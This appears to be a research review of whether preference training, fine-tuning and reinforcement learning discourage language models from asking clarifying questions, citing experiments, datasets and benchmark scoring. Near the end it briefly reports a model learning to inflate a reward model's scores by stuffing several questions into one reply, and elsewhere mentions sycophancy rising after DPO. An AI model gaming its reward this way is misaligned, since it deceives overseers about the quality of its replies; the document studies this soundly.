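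Better instructions might help raters look ahead. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested three ways to get people to judge by a chosen standard: showing them the quantities behind it, training them to use it, and rewording the question they answer. All three had significant effects.

### Too little practice with its own mistakes

Even perfect ratings would leave a mismatch between training and use, called covariate shift. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to train on conversations, which treats everything before the last reply as fixed and trains the model only on that reply. A person or another model has usually written the earlier replies, but in use the model has to continue from its own.

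If the assistant in every training conversation asked which sport the user meant, the model would learn how to continue after a question, but not how to recover after wrongly assuming soccer. If the assistant always guessed instead, the model would get no practice at using the user's answer, so asking would help it less.

Gao and colleagues blame covariate shift for models' failure to ask about missing information and to correct their own mistakes in maths. They therefore train the model on conversations it generates itself. In tests with a simulated user, this model did better than models trained by standard methods, particularly in later turns, as their explanation predicts. SFT has the same problem as preference training, because it also teaches a model to continue conversations it didn't write.

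### Do reward models favour answers over questions?

Reward models have several biases that could count against questions. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote replies to exaggerate one trait at a time, such as length or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They compared the choices of four reward models and three general models acting as judges with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs of replies per trait.

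The reward models preferred the reply with more structure, such as a numbered list, 89.5% of the time, and the wordier reply 60.1% of the time. Overall, they disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs. They did worst on vagueness and jargon, where they disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs that tested structure, because people like lists too.

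Some of this bias may come from the human choices used in training. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two replies was structured, people chose the structured one 65.5% of the time.

"Which sport do you mean?" is short, specific and unstructured. A long list covering every sport, or a vague answer that fits them all, has more of the features these models reward. But Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test questions, so this is only a reason to suspect that the models are biased against them.

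That argument can no longer rely on reward models scoring long answers higher. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths. An older one scored long answers higher, while several newer ones scored them lower, sometimes enough to rank a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

The models penalized uncertainty more consistently. All five rated a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer began that way, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. An assistant that asks a clarifying question also admits that it doesn't know something, so its reply might score lower for the same reason. However, three of the five models came from the same developer and shared a training method, so the five results aren't fully independent.

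Zhang and colleagues used a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies to rank clarifying questions against each other. They then trained three models with DPO to ask the kind of question it ranked higher. On a 100-point measure of how well the final answers matched what users wanted, Llama 2 improved from 25.9 to 28.3 and Gemma from 28.8 to 29.5, while Llama 3 fell from 31.5 to 30.9. The reward model was evidently not very good at identifying useful questions. The experiment didn't test whether it also rates answers above questions, which would be a different weakness.

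### What people prefer when they see the result

People often like being asked a clarifying question when they know what they will get in return. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) had three people consider 100 ambiguous questions and choose whether the assistant should list the answers to every interpretation or ask what the user meant and then give one answer. A majority preferred asking for 59 questions and the list for 33, with no majority for the other 8. All three preferred the list only when a question had three interpretations or fewer, presumably because longer lists are tedious to read. The comparison didn't include a single guess, which is what assistants usually offer.

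In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) built a coding assistant that asks about unclear requests before it writes code. Users preferred its final answers to those of an ordinary assistant in about 80% of cases. The model had only a billion parameters, though. A stronger one might guess correctly more often and so gain less from asking.

In an experiment with 180 people, *Is That Clear?* found that answering two questions first made users more satisfied with the assistant (5.3 out of 7, against 4.9). These users asked for changes to suit their preferences after 11% of replies, compared with 19% for users who weren't asked anything. Few found the questions much extra effort.

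The questions also made people less critical. The researchers had planted a mistake in two of the three replies each person saw, such as a delivery date after the user's deadline. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty replies unchanged, while the others accepted 39%. They were most likely to accept a mistake in a part of the task that the assistant had asked about. Ratings of whole conversations could therefore be wrong in the other direction, giving assistants too much credit for asking.

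In all three experiments, people judged a question together with what followed it. They never had to choose between a question alone and a direct answer, which is the choice raters face in single-turn preference training. A more direct test is to count the questions in the replies that raters preferred and in those they rejected.

### The case for answering first

Raters who mark questions down may sometimes be right, because models often ask at the wrong time. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested a model on identifying what a user was referring to, with a penalty for each question it asked. By default, the model asked in 52% of the cases that needed no question and in only 26% of the ambiguous ones. Its answers were no more accurate than when it never asked, so the questions lowered its score from 0.584 to 0.486.

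Asking too many questions can also cancel out the benefit of understanding the user. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), K2-Think V2 worked out what users meant relatively often but took so many turns that its overall score was strongly negative, while GPT-4.1 came close to the best possible score.

Some users prefer a provisional answer straight away. *LikeBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants adapt to individual users, includes simulated users who want the assistant to state its assumptions and carry on. Other simulated users want a best guess followed by exactly one question, or one precise question before the answer. The benchmark's designers defined these types, so they don't show how common each preference is among real people.

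An assistant could adjust to such differences if it were told how much a question would inconvenience the user. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trained a model to choose between giving one answer, giving several and asking a question, under many different penalties for asking. The model's average score improved at every penalty tested.

Single-turn preference training should discourage a guess followed by a question less than it discourages a question alone, because the rater sees an answer. Guessing and then asking may be the best reply anyway for a task like the football question, where a wrong guess is easy to spot and correct. It is riskier when the user explains a long task bit by bit, since the assistant may keep relying on its first guess after the user has corrected it.

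## Do questions become rarer during preference training?

The main study to count questions before and after preference training found that follow-up questions became 20–26% rarer. Clarifying questions were rare from the start and showed no consistent change. The study used small models from 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated it on newer ones. Several preference datasets favour answers over questions, but at least one recent mixture rewards asking for missing information.

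### Putting a model in the expert's seat

In *Grounding Gaps* (2023), Shaikh and colleagues compared models' replies with people's. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections in which one speaker acts as the expert: a supporter comforting someone in distress, a teacher giving an English lesson, or a persuader asking for a donation to charity. At each of the expert's turns, they gave a model the conversation so far and told it to play the expert and write the next message. They always used the human expert's earlier messages in the history, not the model's, so the model and the human replied to the same conversation.

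GPT-4 labelled the messages for three acts: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments. An acknowledgment is a message, such as "I understand", that only shows understanding.

The researchers measured how often each act occurred, and used Cohen's kappa to measure whether the model and the human used it at the same points:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of messages on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose a model and a supporter each ask follow-up questions in 28% of their messages, but independently of each other. In about 8% of messages both ask, and in about 52% neither does, so they agree on about 60% by chance, and κ is 0. If they agreed on 80%, κ would be 0.5.

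GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, used all three acts less than people did. These are the percentages of messages containing each one:

| Conversations | Follow-ups: GPT-3.5 / human | Clarifications: GPT-3.5 / human | Acknowledgments: GPT-3.5 / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 10.8 / 27.9 | 0.0 / 3.1 | 1.1 / 12.9 |
| English lessons | 11.6 / 12.0 | 0.6 / 3.8 | 5.7 / 16.6 |
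| Persuasion | 1.7 / 8.2 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 1.8 / 6.1 |

The paper's best-known figure, that models were 77.5% less likely than humans to use these acts, is the average of three reported gaps: 64.3% for follow-ups, 83.4% for acknowledgments and 84.8% for clarifications. The rates in the table give a smaller gap for follow-ups, about 48% on average and almost none in English lessons. GPT-3.5 almost never asked for clarification, and Shaikh and colleagues later found that AI assistants seldom do so in real chat logs. The human experts also rarely asked for clarification, doing so in at most 4% of their messages.

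In the emotional support conversations, GPT-3.5's agreement with the human supporters was 0.12 for follow-ups, 0.03 for acknowledgments and 0 for clarifications. The researchers also recruited people who described themselves as therapists or counsellors, and had two of them write the next message at each of 50 points in the conversations. The pairs' agreement was 0.36 for follow-ups, 0.29 for acknowledgments and 0.48 for clarifications, though the last figure is based on only four clarifications. Even professionals often disagree about when to ask, so a model can choose differently from the original supporter without being wrong.

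GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older-style OpenAI model, asked follow-up questions in 29% of its messages, about as often as the supporters. The chat version of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so in only 11–12% of theirs. The researchers therefore suspected newer training methods, but OpenAI's models are closed, so they studied open ones.

### Before and after preference training

They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, in two stages. The first was SFT, with three passes over UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations. The second was DPO, with three passes over UltraFeedback, a set of AI-judged comparisons. They saved ten checkpoints (copies of the model partway through training) in each stage and ran each one on the emotional support conversations.

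Agreement with the supporters showed no trend during SFT. During DPO it fell as training went on, with a correlation of −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.78 for clarifications and −0.89 for acknowledgments. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfectly straight decline. These figures show how steadily agreement fell, but not how far. For that, the rates and κ values before and after DPO are more useful:

| Act | Rate before DPO | Rate after DPO | κ before | κ after |
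|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-ups | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Clarifications | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Acknowledgments | 12.1% | 19.1% | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Shaikh and colleagues write that preference training reduced follow-ups, clarifications and acknowledgments regardless of the model or algorithm. For Mistral, only follow-ups became rarer. Clarifications roughly doubled and acknowledgments rose by more than half, so the three acts together went from 33% of messages to 36%.

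The rise in clarifications probably means nothing, since it amounts to about five extra questions in a test of roughly 1,100 supporter messages. GPT-4 could have produced most of the rise by mislabelling 2% of the follow-ups.

The fall in agreement is more consistent, but the evidence for it also has weaknesses. The before-and-after differences in κ are all within the margins of error. The researchers also started DPO from the SFT checkpoint that agreed best with humans. Chance had probably raised that checkpoint's score a little, so some decline was likely whatever they did next. Chance can't easily explain a steady fall over ten later checkpoints, but all ten came from a single training run.

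Overtraining might contribute too. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, found that preference training improves performance up to a point, after which more training harms it. The model's developers made one pass over their data, while Shaikh and colleagues made three.

The second test used versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on choices made by people. Some had gone through DPO and others through PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, as in the classic recipe. This table gives the rate of each act, with κ in brackets:

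| Version | Follow-ups | Clarifications | Acknowledgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.6% (0.18) | 3.0% (0.14) | 15.3% (0.23) |
| SFT | 15.2% (0.19) | 2.2% (0.14) | 16.7% (0.29) |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.2% (0.12) | 2.1% (0.05) | 16.1% (0.18) |
| SFT, then PPO | 12.1% (0.13) | 2.6% (0.07) | 14.1% (0.20) |

By the paper's averages, DPO lowered the rates by 12.1% and agreement by 42.5%, while PPO lowered them by 7.0% and 39.0%. Under PPO, clarifications rose from 2.2% to 2.6% even though the average rate fell. Clarifications fell most during SFT, before any preference training.

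The two models' results agree on follow-ups, which fell by 20% in Mistral after DPO, and in Llama by 26% after DPO and 20% after PPO. This is reasonable evidence that preference training on the data of the time made small models less likely to ask questions. But a supporter's follow-ups mostly show interest and keep someone talking, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether preference training discourages clarifying questions, such as asking for the budget before booking a flight.

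### Do raters reject questions?

If preference training makes questions rarer, the rejected replies in its data should contain questions more often than the preferred ones. Shaikh and colleagues found questions in 18.4% of rejected replies and 13.8% of preferred replies in the UltraFeedback dataset. The dataset has too many replies for chance to explain the difference.

The reason for this pattern is less clear. The search counted every question, including any polite "Would you like to know more?" at the end of a full answer. Weaker replies might also contain more questions but be rejected for other reasons. A model trained on these pairs could still learn to avoid questions, because DPO isn't given the reason one reply was preferred.

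Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, examined seven widely used preference datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained a small neural network to break the difference between two replies into a few recurring features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning, for replies of equal length. Several of the features concerned questions:

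| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice, without asking for clarification | +31 |
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions | +7 |
| PRISM | A follow-up question to clarify or elaborate | −5 |
| Chatbot Arena | An immediate answer without clarifying questions | −3 |
| Chatbot Arena | Clarifying questions or caveats before the answer | −4 |
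| Tülu 3 | A request for clarification when something is missing or unclear | +4 |

HH-RLHF is an early set of human comparisons from Anthropic, and PRISM contains conversations about values and controversial subjects. Chatbot Arena is a public site where users compare models. The two Chatbot Arena features are nearly opposites and both have small negative effects, so its data show no clear preference.

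The Reddit feature with the 31-point result combines directness, brevity and the absence of questions, and any of these could account for the result. On another Reddit feature, replies without follow-up questions did 9 points worse. The HH-RLHF results are also more mixed than their row shows. Replies with specific details, including well-aimed clarifying questions, did 6 points better there, so raters may mainly have disliked vague questions.

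Even so, Reddit and HH-RLHF were two of the three datasets used to preference-train the Llama models that asked fewer follow-ups. This fits the theory that models learn from the comparisons to avoid asking questions. Movva and colleagues stress that their features only correlate with people's choices, but also that a model can learn from a correlation even if it doesn't reflect what the rater cared about.

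The result for Tülu 3's training data is the main evidence against a general bias. It suggests that single-turn ratings can reward questions, at least when one is obviously needed.

### Telling the model to ask

Shaikh and colleagues also tried a prompt that told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying questions when necessary, to use follow-ups and acknowledgments, and not to overdo any of them. Follow-ups rose from 11% of its messages to 42%, well above the human supporters' 28%. Clarifications rose from zero to 1.2%, but they came in the wrong places, and the model's agreement with the human supporters on when to ask was slightly worse than chance.

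The researchers conclude that prompting adds many questions but little agreement. That seems right for clarifications but too harsh for follow-ups, where κ rose from 0.12 to 0.26, more than half of the way to the 0.36 that pairs of professionals achieved.

A newer model given similar encouragement had the same problem, but worse. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, made vague requests by removing details from complete ones that people had sent to a commercial assistant. Qwen3.5-27B asked questions in response to only 1.6% of the vague requests. A prompt encouraging questions made the model ask more often but did not make it better at telling when to ask. With the prompt, it asked questions in response to 38.4% of the vague requests and 42.8% of the complete ones.

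### What newer models add

That study also found that seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked clarifying questions in response to fewer than 11% of requests that lacked important information. It attributes this to training dominated by single-turn supervision, but doesn't compare any model before and after that training.

Such comparisons are easy to set up. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a paper on a different topic, lists ten open models whose developers have published checkpoints from successive training stages, including several versions of OLMo and Tülu. No study appears to have counted how many questions these models ask at each stage.

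*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest indirect evidence. It tested how often Tülu 3 abstained when it should after each stage of training. Abstaining included asking for clarification, but also saying "I don't know" or pointing out a false assumption. SFT and DPO improved abstention in most situations, but not when the context lacked a necessary detail, such as a maths problem without its opening sentences. The model became worse at abstaining on those questions, with a sharp drop during SFT.

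Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the SFT data contained too few incomplete problems. Llama 7B's clarifications also fell most during SFT, so imitating example replies may discourage clarification more than the preference training that follows. Later reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reduced abstention further. However, abstention rates don't measure how often a model asks questions, and a model could abstain less while asking more.

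Differences between finished assistants also suggest that preference training doesn't always suppress questions. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) asked models for advice on major personal decisions. GPT-4o asked no questions in 42% of its replies, while DeepSeek-Chat asked six or more in 61% of its replies and o4-mini did so in 51%. All of these assistants had extensive training after pretraining, and whatever that training included, some of them still asked more questions than most people would want to answer.

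Open models may also be a poor guide to commercial ones. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested whether models become more agreeable when a user ends a question with "right?". The open OLMo, Tülu and Nemotron models behaved like older assistants, while recent frontier models resisted the effect. The paper suggests that frontier developers may use a training step that the open recipes lack. Such a difference in training could also affect how often models ask questions.

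### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

Counting questions at each published checkpoint could show whether they become rarer but not why, because several things change between checkpoints. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B Instruct started from a model already trained to reason, then learned from about 2.2 million examples. Its DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs, some from multi-turn conversations. If questions became rarer between those two checkpoints, the cause could be the DPO algorithm, the new prompts or the raters' choices.

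A study of sycophancy shows how to separate these. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B agreed with users' mistaken or unsupported views more than twice as often after DPO as before it. The researchers then trained copies of the same SFT checkpoint on different parts of the DPO data. A copy trained on pairs judged by GPT-4.1 was less sycophantic than one trained on pairs labelled by a simple rule. Both copies started from the same model, so the difference must have come from the data.

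An experiment on questions could go further and keep the replies the same too. Researchers would take one SFT checkpoint and a set of incomplete requests, each with two candidate replies, one that asks and one that answers. They would train three copies of the model for the same number of steps, changing only the labels:

- In the first copy's data, raters choose between the replies without seeing what happens next.
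- In the second, raters choose after seeing how each conversation turns out.
- In the third, a coin toss decides, which shows what the training does when the labels carry no information.

If the first copy asked fewer questions than the third, the raters' choices would be the cause. If it also asked fewer than the second, hiding the rest of the conversation would be part of the cause. There is no reason to expect DPO itself to suppress questions, since *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes earlier work that used DPO to teach models to ask, by scoring each question on the final answer it led to. Zhang, Knox and Choi came closest to this design when they compared two ways of labelling the same candidate questions.

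The researchers would need to repeat the training several times, since one run can drift by chance. They would also need to test each trained model on complete versions of the same requests, because otherwise a model that had learned to ask about everything would look like a success.

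## Do multi-turn failures have causes other than preference training?

Multi-turn failures do have other causes. SFT and reinforcement learning on checkable answers can both make a model less likely to point out that something is missing, and an assistant's earlier replies can make its later ones worse. Lapses of attention explain little of the problem in short conversations. Another theory, that assistants misread what users want, rests on an experiment that fits other explanations at least as well.

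Each of the main rival explanations makes a prediction that researchers can test:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Models see few clarifying questions in pretraining or SFT | The failures appear before preference training, and more such examples reduce them |
| Reinforcement learning rewards one complete, checkable answer | Models ask less and repeat themselves more after that stage |
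| Models lose track of long text | Filler does as much harm as real replies, and short conversations cause little trouble |
| Models stick to their own earlier replies | Removing those replies restores the score |
| Users don't correct mistakes | Clear corrections restore the score |

If preference training causes the failures, they should appear or worsen between the SFT version of a model and the preference-trained one. A direct test would run the base, SFT and preference-trained versions of one model through the same sharded conversations. No study appears to have done this, so the evidence comes from narrower experiments.

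### Other stages of training

A shortage of clarifying questions in pretraining doesn't look like the main problem. In Shaikh's 2023 study, the base version of Llama 7B asked for clarification about as often as the human supporters did, but it asked less often after supervised fine-tuning.

Kirichenko and colleagues saw abstention drop during Tülu 3's SFT, which also suggests that this stage contributes. They found consistent results in a version of the model almost nine times larger and in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which went through repeated rounds of SFT and DPO. Testing their guess about the cause would require adding incomplete problems to the SFT data and repeating the training.

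*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports a test of that kind for reinforcement learning. Standard training made models more likely to give confident answers to maths problems that have no answer. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, models learned to recognise them with little loss of accuracy, though a share of 50% could reduce accuracy on ordinary problems. So reinforcement learning doesn't have to discourage caution, though it does when every training problem has an answer.

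Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, with the ordinary assistants they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They often expressed doubts in their reasoning that they left out of the final answer, and letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate but no better at abstaining. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, though, because both models learned to reason by imitating other models' written reasoning.

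Reinforcement learning may also make models repeat themselves. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* measured the share of a model's successive answers to a problem that were new. This share fell after single-turn reinforcement learning in every model tested, from 58% to 52% in one case and from 38% to 15% in another. The researchers then trained a model this way, and it gave the same wrong answer five times in a row on 70% of the problems it never solved.

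Their explanation is that training concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers. If q(y) is the probability of answer y, two independent attempts match with probability

Σ q(y)²

A model that splits evenly between two answers repeats itself half the time. If it gives one of them 90% of the time, it repeats itself 82% of the time. This calculation assumes the model ignores the feedback, so it explains why such a model would repeat itself but not why it ignores the user. The feedback was also just a request to try again, whereas each message in a sharded conversation supplies a new fact, which gives the model a much better reason to change its answer.

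### Losing track of the text

Sharded conversations are too short for length to be a plausible main cause of the drop. On the maths task, five small models averaged between about 1,000 and 1,900 tokens (words or pieces of words) per conversation, according to *Found in Conversation*. Models of that size can usually read tens of thousands. Filler experiments support this, since replacing the assistant's replies with neutral text helped just as much when the filler was as long as the replies.

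A model could still overlook facts in a short conversation, in which case reminding it of them should help. One experiment gave GPT-4o-mini Mem0, a tool that stores facts from a conversation and retrieves them when they seem relevant, but the model's average on sharded tasks rose only from 53.6 to 56.5. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every message did more in Laban and Hayashi's test, where it recovered 31% of GPT-4o-mini's loss. Forgetting may therefore contribute to multi-turn failures without being their main cause.

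Li and colleagues, who replaced assistant replies with "Acknowledged" in their September 2026 test, also looked for signs of misplaced attention inside Qwen3-14B. How much the model attended to an earlier reply didn't show whether that reply was harming its final answer or making no difference. Other internal measures gave different results on different tasks.

Length may do more to explain the decline over 50-message conversations in *SEQUOR*.

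### Sticking to earlier replies

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute most multi-turn errors to assistants' tendency to keep following earlier reasoning after new information has made it obsolete. In their example, an assistant advises a user in a hurry to order a car. When the user then mentions a tight budget, the assistant still recommends the car but suggests finding people to share it, which takes time the user doesn't have.

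GPT-4o rated how closely each final answer followed the reasoning in the reply before it. Most answers followed it closely, and right and wrong answers did so about equally. This suggests that models build on their previous reply without checking whether its reasoning is sound.

GPT-4o then classified each wrong final answer as caused by an earlier reply that was wrong, an earlier reply that was reasonable but misleading, or a new mistake in the last reply. To rule out problems that were too hard, the researchers used only those that the model being tested usually solved when it had all the information at once. GPT-4o traced 70–90% of the errors to earlier replies.

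That figure probably overstates the effect. Almost any full answer given before the last fact arrives will be wrong, so a judge looking for an earlier mistake will nearly always find one, whether or not it affected the outcome. Experiments that remove the assistant's earlier replies give better evidence.

On average, removing them recovered only about a seventh of the lost score in Li and colleagues' test. The average is small because it combines large effects in opposite directions. These are the results for the 1,924 conversations on tasks with a right or wrong answer:

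| Original result | Conversations | Changed after removing earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 595 | 303 became right |
| Right | 1,329 | 195 became wrong |

The net gain is 108 conversations, or about 6 percentage points. A system that could predict which conversations to clear would gain up to 16 points. For comparison, the five models lost an average of 19 points across all six tasks. The 16-point gain is partly due to luck, because some wrong answers would have come out right on a second attempt with nothing removed.

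The effect also depends on the model. Four of the five models did better on average without their earlier replies, but DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15 points. Removing a single reply from conversations that had gone badly helped 32% of the time, made no difference 58% of the time and did harm 11% of the time. How recent the reply was barely predicted the outcome, so a simple rule such as "keep only the last reply" won't work well.

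Huang and colleagues, whose work on WildChat found contamination between replies, ran a similar test on 103 sharded maths problems. Accuracy partly recovered when they hid the assistant's earlier replies. In some of the conversations that recovered, the model had invented a detail early on and treated it as a fact. In another, it had carried faulty reasoning through several replies and so declared the problem impossible. Li and colleagues found no such clear benefit in maths. The two teams used different models, and Huang and colleagues also told theirs that the earlier replies were hidden and that the latest message should be the focus.

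Hiding the model's earlier replies worked less well in real conversations, where it modestly reduced quality. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping it in full. A summary may keep what the user needs to refer back to while dropping most of the detail the model would otherwise copy.

### The "Intent Mismatch" argument

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that assistants fail because they misjudge what the user wants, and not because they can't do the task. They separate the two steps with a formula:

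P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

Here C is the conversation so far, R is the reply, I is a possible user intention, and the sum is over all possible intentions. P(I | C) is the chance that the model infers intention I from the conversation, and P(R | I) is the chance that it gives reply R after inferring I. Suppose a model correctly identifies the task 60% of the time, solves 95% of the tasks it identifies, and always fails when it misidentifies the task. It will succeed 57% of the time, even though it is very good at the task itself.

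The first step, working out what the user wants, is difficult because people leave things out and may use the same words to mean different things. Liu and colleagues argue that guessing is a rational response, because training rewards helpful replies and often penalises evasive ones. The model therefore answers as if the user were typical. When the real user adds another fragment without objecting, the model treats this as agreement and builds on the wrong guess. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor better training can solve the problem alone.

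Their remedy is a mediator, a language model placed between the user and the assistant. It rewrites the conversation as one complete request in the user's voice, and the assistant answers that request. Another model writes a few general rules for the mediator by comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions for the same tasks. This takes five examples per type of task and no retraining.

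They tested the mediator on the four sharded tasks with a right or wrong answer:

| Model | Complete instruction | One piece per message | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper prints 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with complete instructions, but the four task scores it lists average 91.1.)

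The mediator recovered 57–62% of each model's loss and made the results more consistent from run to run. The pieces came in a logical order, so a confusing order doesn't explain the drop. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking reasons at length before it answers and still lost more than a third of its score, which supports the claim that reasoning doesn't fix the problem.

### Does the argument hold up?

The theory depends on the user having left out information. Liu and colleagues write that when users omit important details, those details are "simply absent" from the conversation. That is true at the start of a sharded conversation, but by the end the user has revealed every piece. They later acknowledge that the model usually has the facts and fails to apply them.

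Their own measure of uncertainty makes the difficulty clear. Let H be the uncertainty about what the user wants, U the user's messages and A the assistant's replies. Then

H(I | U, A) ≤ H(I | U)

Models kept about 95% of their score when they saw all the pieces in one message, so the pieces contain nearly everything they need. Seeing the assistant's replies as well can't, on average, leave an ideal reader less certain. A shortage of information therefore doesn't explain the failures at the end of the conversation, and better training can help. *Found in Conversation* closed most of the gap that way.

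The formula also assumes that the reply depends only on the intention that the model has settled on. This excludes the main rival explanation, that a bad earlier answer can keep doing harm even after the model understands the task. Laban and Hayashi's recap experiment suggests that this harm does occur, since a failed conversation still lowered GPT-4o's score after the user had restated everything.

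Liu and colleagues offer further evidence that scale doesn't matter. They reanalysed Laban and Hayashi's results and report that performance degrades by a "remarkably constant" 60% or so across models. But the average loss in Laban and Hayashi's study was 39%, so 60% seems to be the share of the score that models kept. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* describes leading models' score of about 0.6 on a similar measure as keeping 60% of their performance. The loss also isn't very constant. In Liu and colleagues' own results, it was 36% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 47% for GPT-5.2. Even a constant loss wouldn't prove that training can't help, since the models might share the same gap in their training.

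The mediator's success has more than one possible explanation. The assistant receives only the rewritten request, so the mediator removes the assistant's earlier replies as well as clarifying what the user wants. One rule the mediator learned was to collect the facts the user had given and ignore what the assistant had said. If models fail because they stick to their earlier replies, removing those replies should help by itself.

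A simpler method might work better. In Laban and Hayashi's test, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 on the same four tasks when it got all the pieces as a list in one message, about 10 points more than with the mediator. The two tests differed in some details, but Liu and colleagues would have needed to include such a list to show that interpreting the user improves on copying out what the user said.

The experiment also provides little evidence about differences between users. All the conversations followed the same simulated pattern, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated users behave much alike. The example rules are general advice on combining facts and don't describe any particular person's habits. A mediator that had learned how one person writes might help that person a great deal, but this experiment couldn't show that.

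The claim that guessing is rational explains the habit in nearly the same way as the case against preference training, but with a more favorable view of the result. It also doesn't settle whether guessing serves the user. When someone asks how much profit Josh made and gives no prices, the assistant has almost no chance of guessing correctly, so a clarifying question would almost always be worth asking.

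### Users who let mistakes stand

Simulated users who rarely object could make the drop look worse than it would be in practice. But telling an assistant that its answer is wrong doesn't reliably solve the problem. Laban and Hayashi tried a recap message that called the answer wrong and restated every fact, and it recovered only about half of the loss.

Chen and colleagues built conversations in which the user gives a complete problem with some wrong values, then corrects them one by one. They report that models often ignored the corrections and kept to their original reasoning. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real chats, where the most common type of contamination was the assistant continuing with an earlier idea despite a new instruction or correction.

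More specific corrections might work better. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves without outside help but can often fix an error once they know where it is. A user who says "You assumed the repairs were free" tells the assistant where the error is. To measure how much this helps, researchers could rerun the sharded conversations with a simulated user who points out each wrong assumption.

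### Which causes fit which failures?

In four of the six sharded tasks, models nearly always gave a full answer in their first reply. At that point a model has no earlier replies to stick to, the user has had no chance to correct anything, and there is usually little text to lose track of. The habits of asking too rarely and answering too early must therefore come mostly from training or from the instructions that developers give the model.

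The evidence that preference training causes multi-turn failures is strongest for the decline in follow-up questions. SFT is more likely to be the cause of failures involving clarifying questions and missing details, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers probably adds to the problem. None of these stages has to cause such failures. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model trained on a preference reward model's scores learned to raise them partly by putting several questions into one reply. Its score on a separate benchmark improved at first and then fell. The same thing happened in training on whole conversations, so training on longer exchanges doesn't by itself correct for a reward model that favors bad replies.

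The assistant's own earlier replies are the cause of performance loss over several messages with the most direct evidence, though removing them all recovers only a small part of the loss. Preference training may contribute indirectly by encouraging the early guesses that later replies build on, but this probably explains less than half of the loss. In *Found in Conversation*, Llama 3.1 8B was trained with SFT to wait or ask until it had all the facts. This recovered about 40% of its loss in maths, though some of that gain may have come from the correct final answers in the training data. The rest of the loss remained even though the model had largely stopped guessing early.

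## Do benchmarks and leaderboards reward answering over asking?

Most benchmarks reward answering over asking. On a test with one right answer, a clarifying question scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. When a person or an AI judge compares a clarifying question with a full answer, they choose without seeing what the question would lead to, though votes on the best-known leaderboard suggest that people dislike questions only slightly. Some newer tests let the conversation continue and give credit for asking good questions.

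### Tests with one right answer

Many well-known benchmarks compare a model's reply with an answer key or run its code against a set of tests. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Nine mark replies right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, an AI model rates replies from 1 to 10, and the rating instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing a made-up fact.

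If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for declining to answer, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than declining whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. A model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical one that declines to answer when it is unsure.

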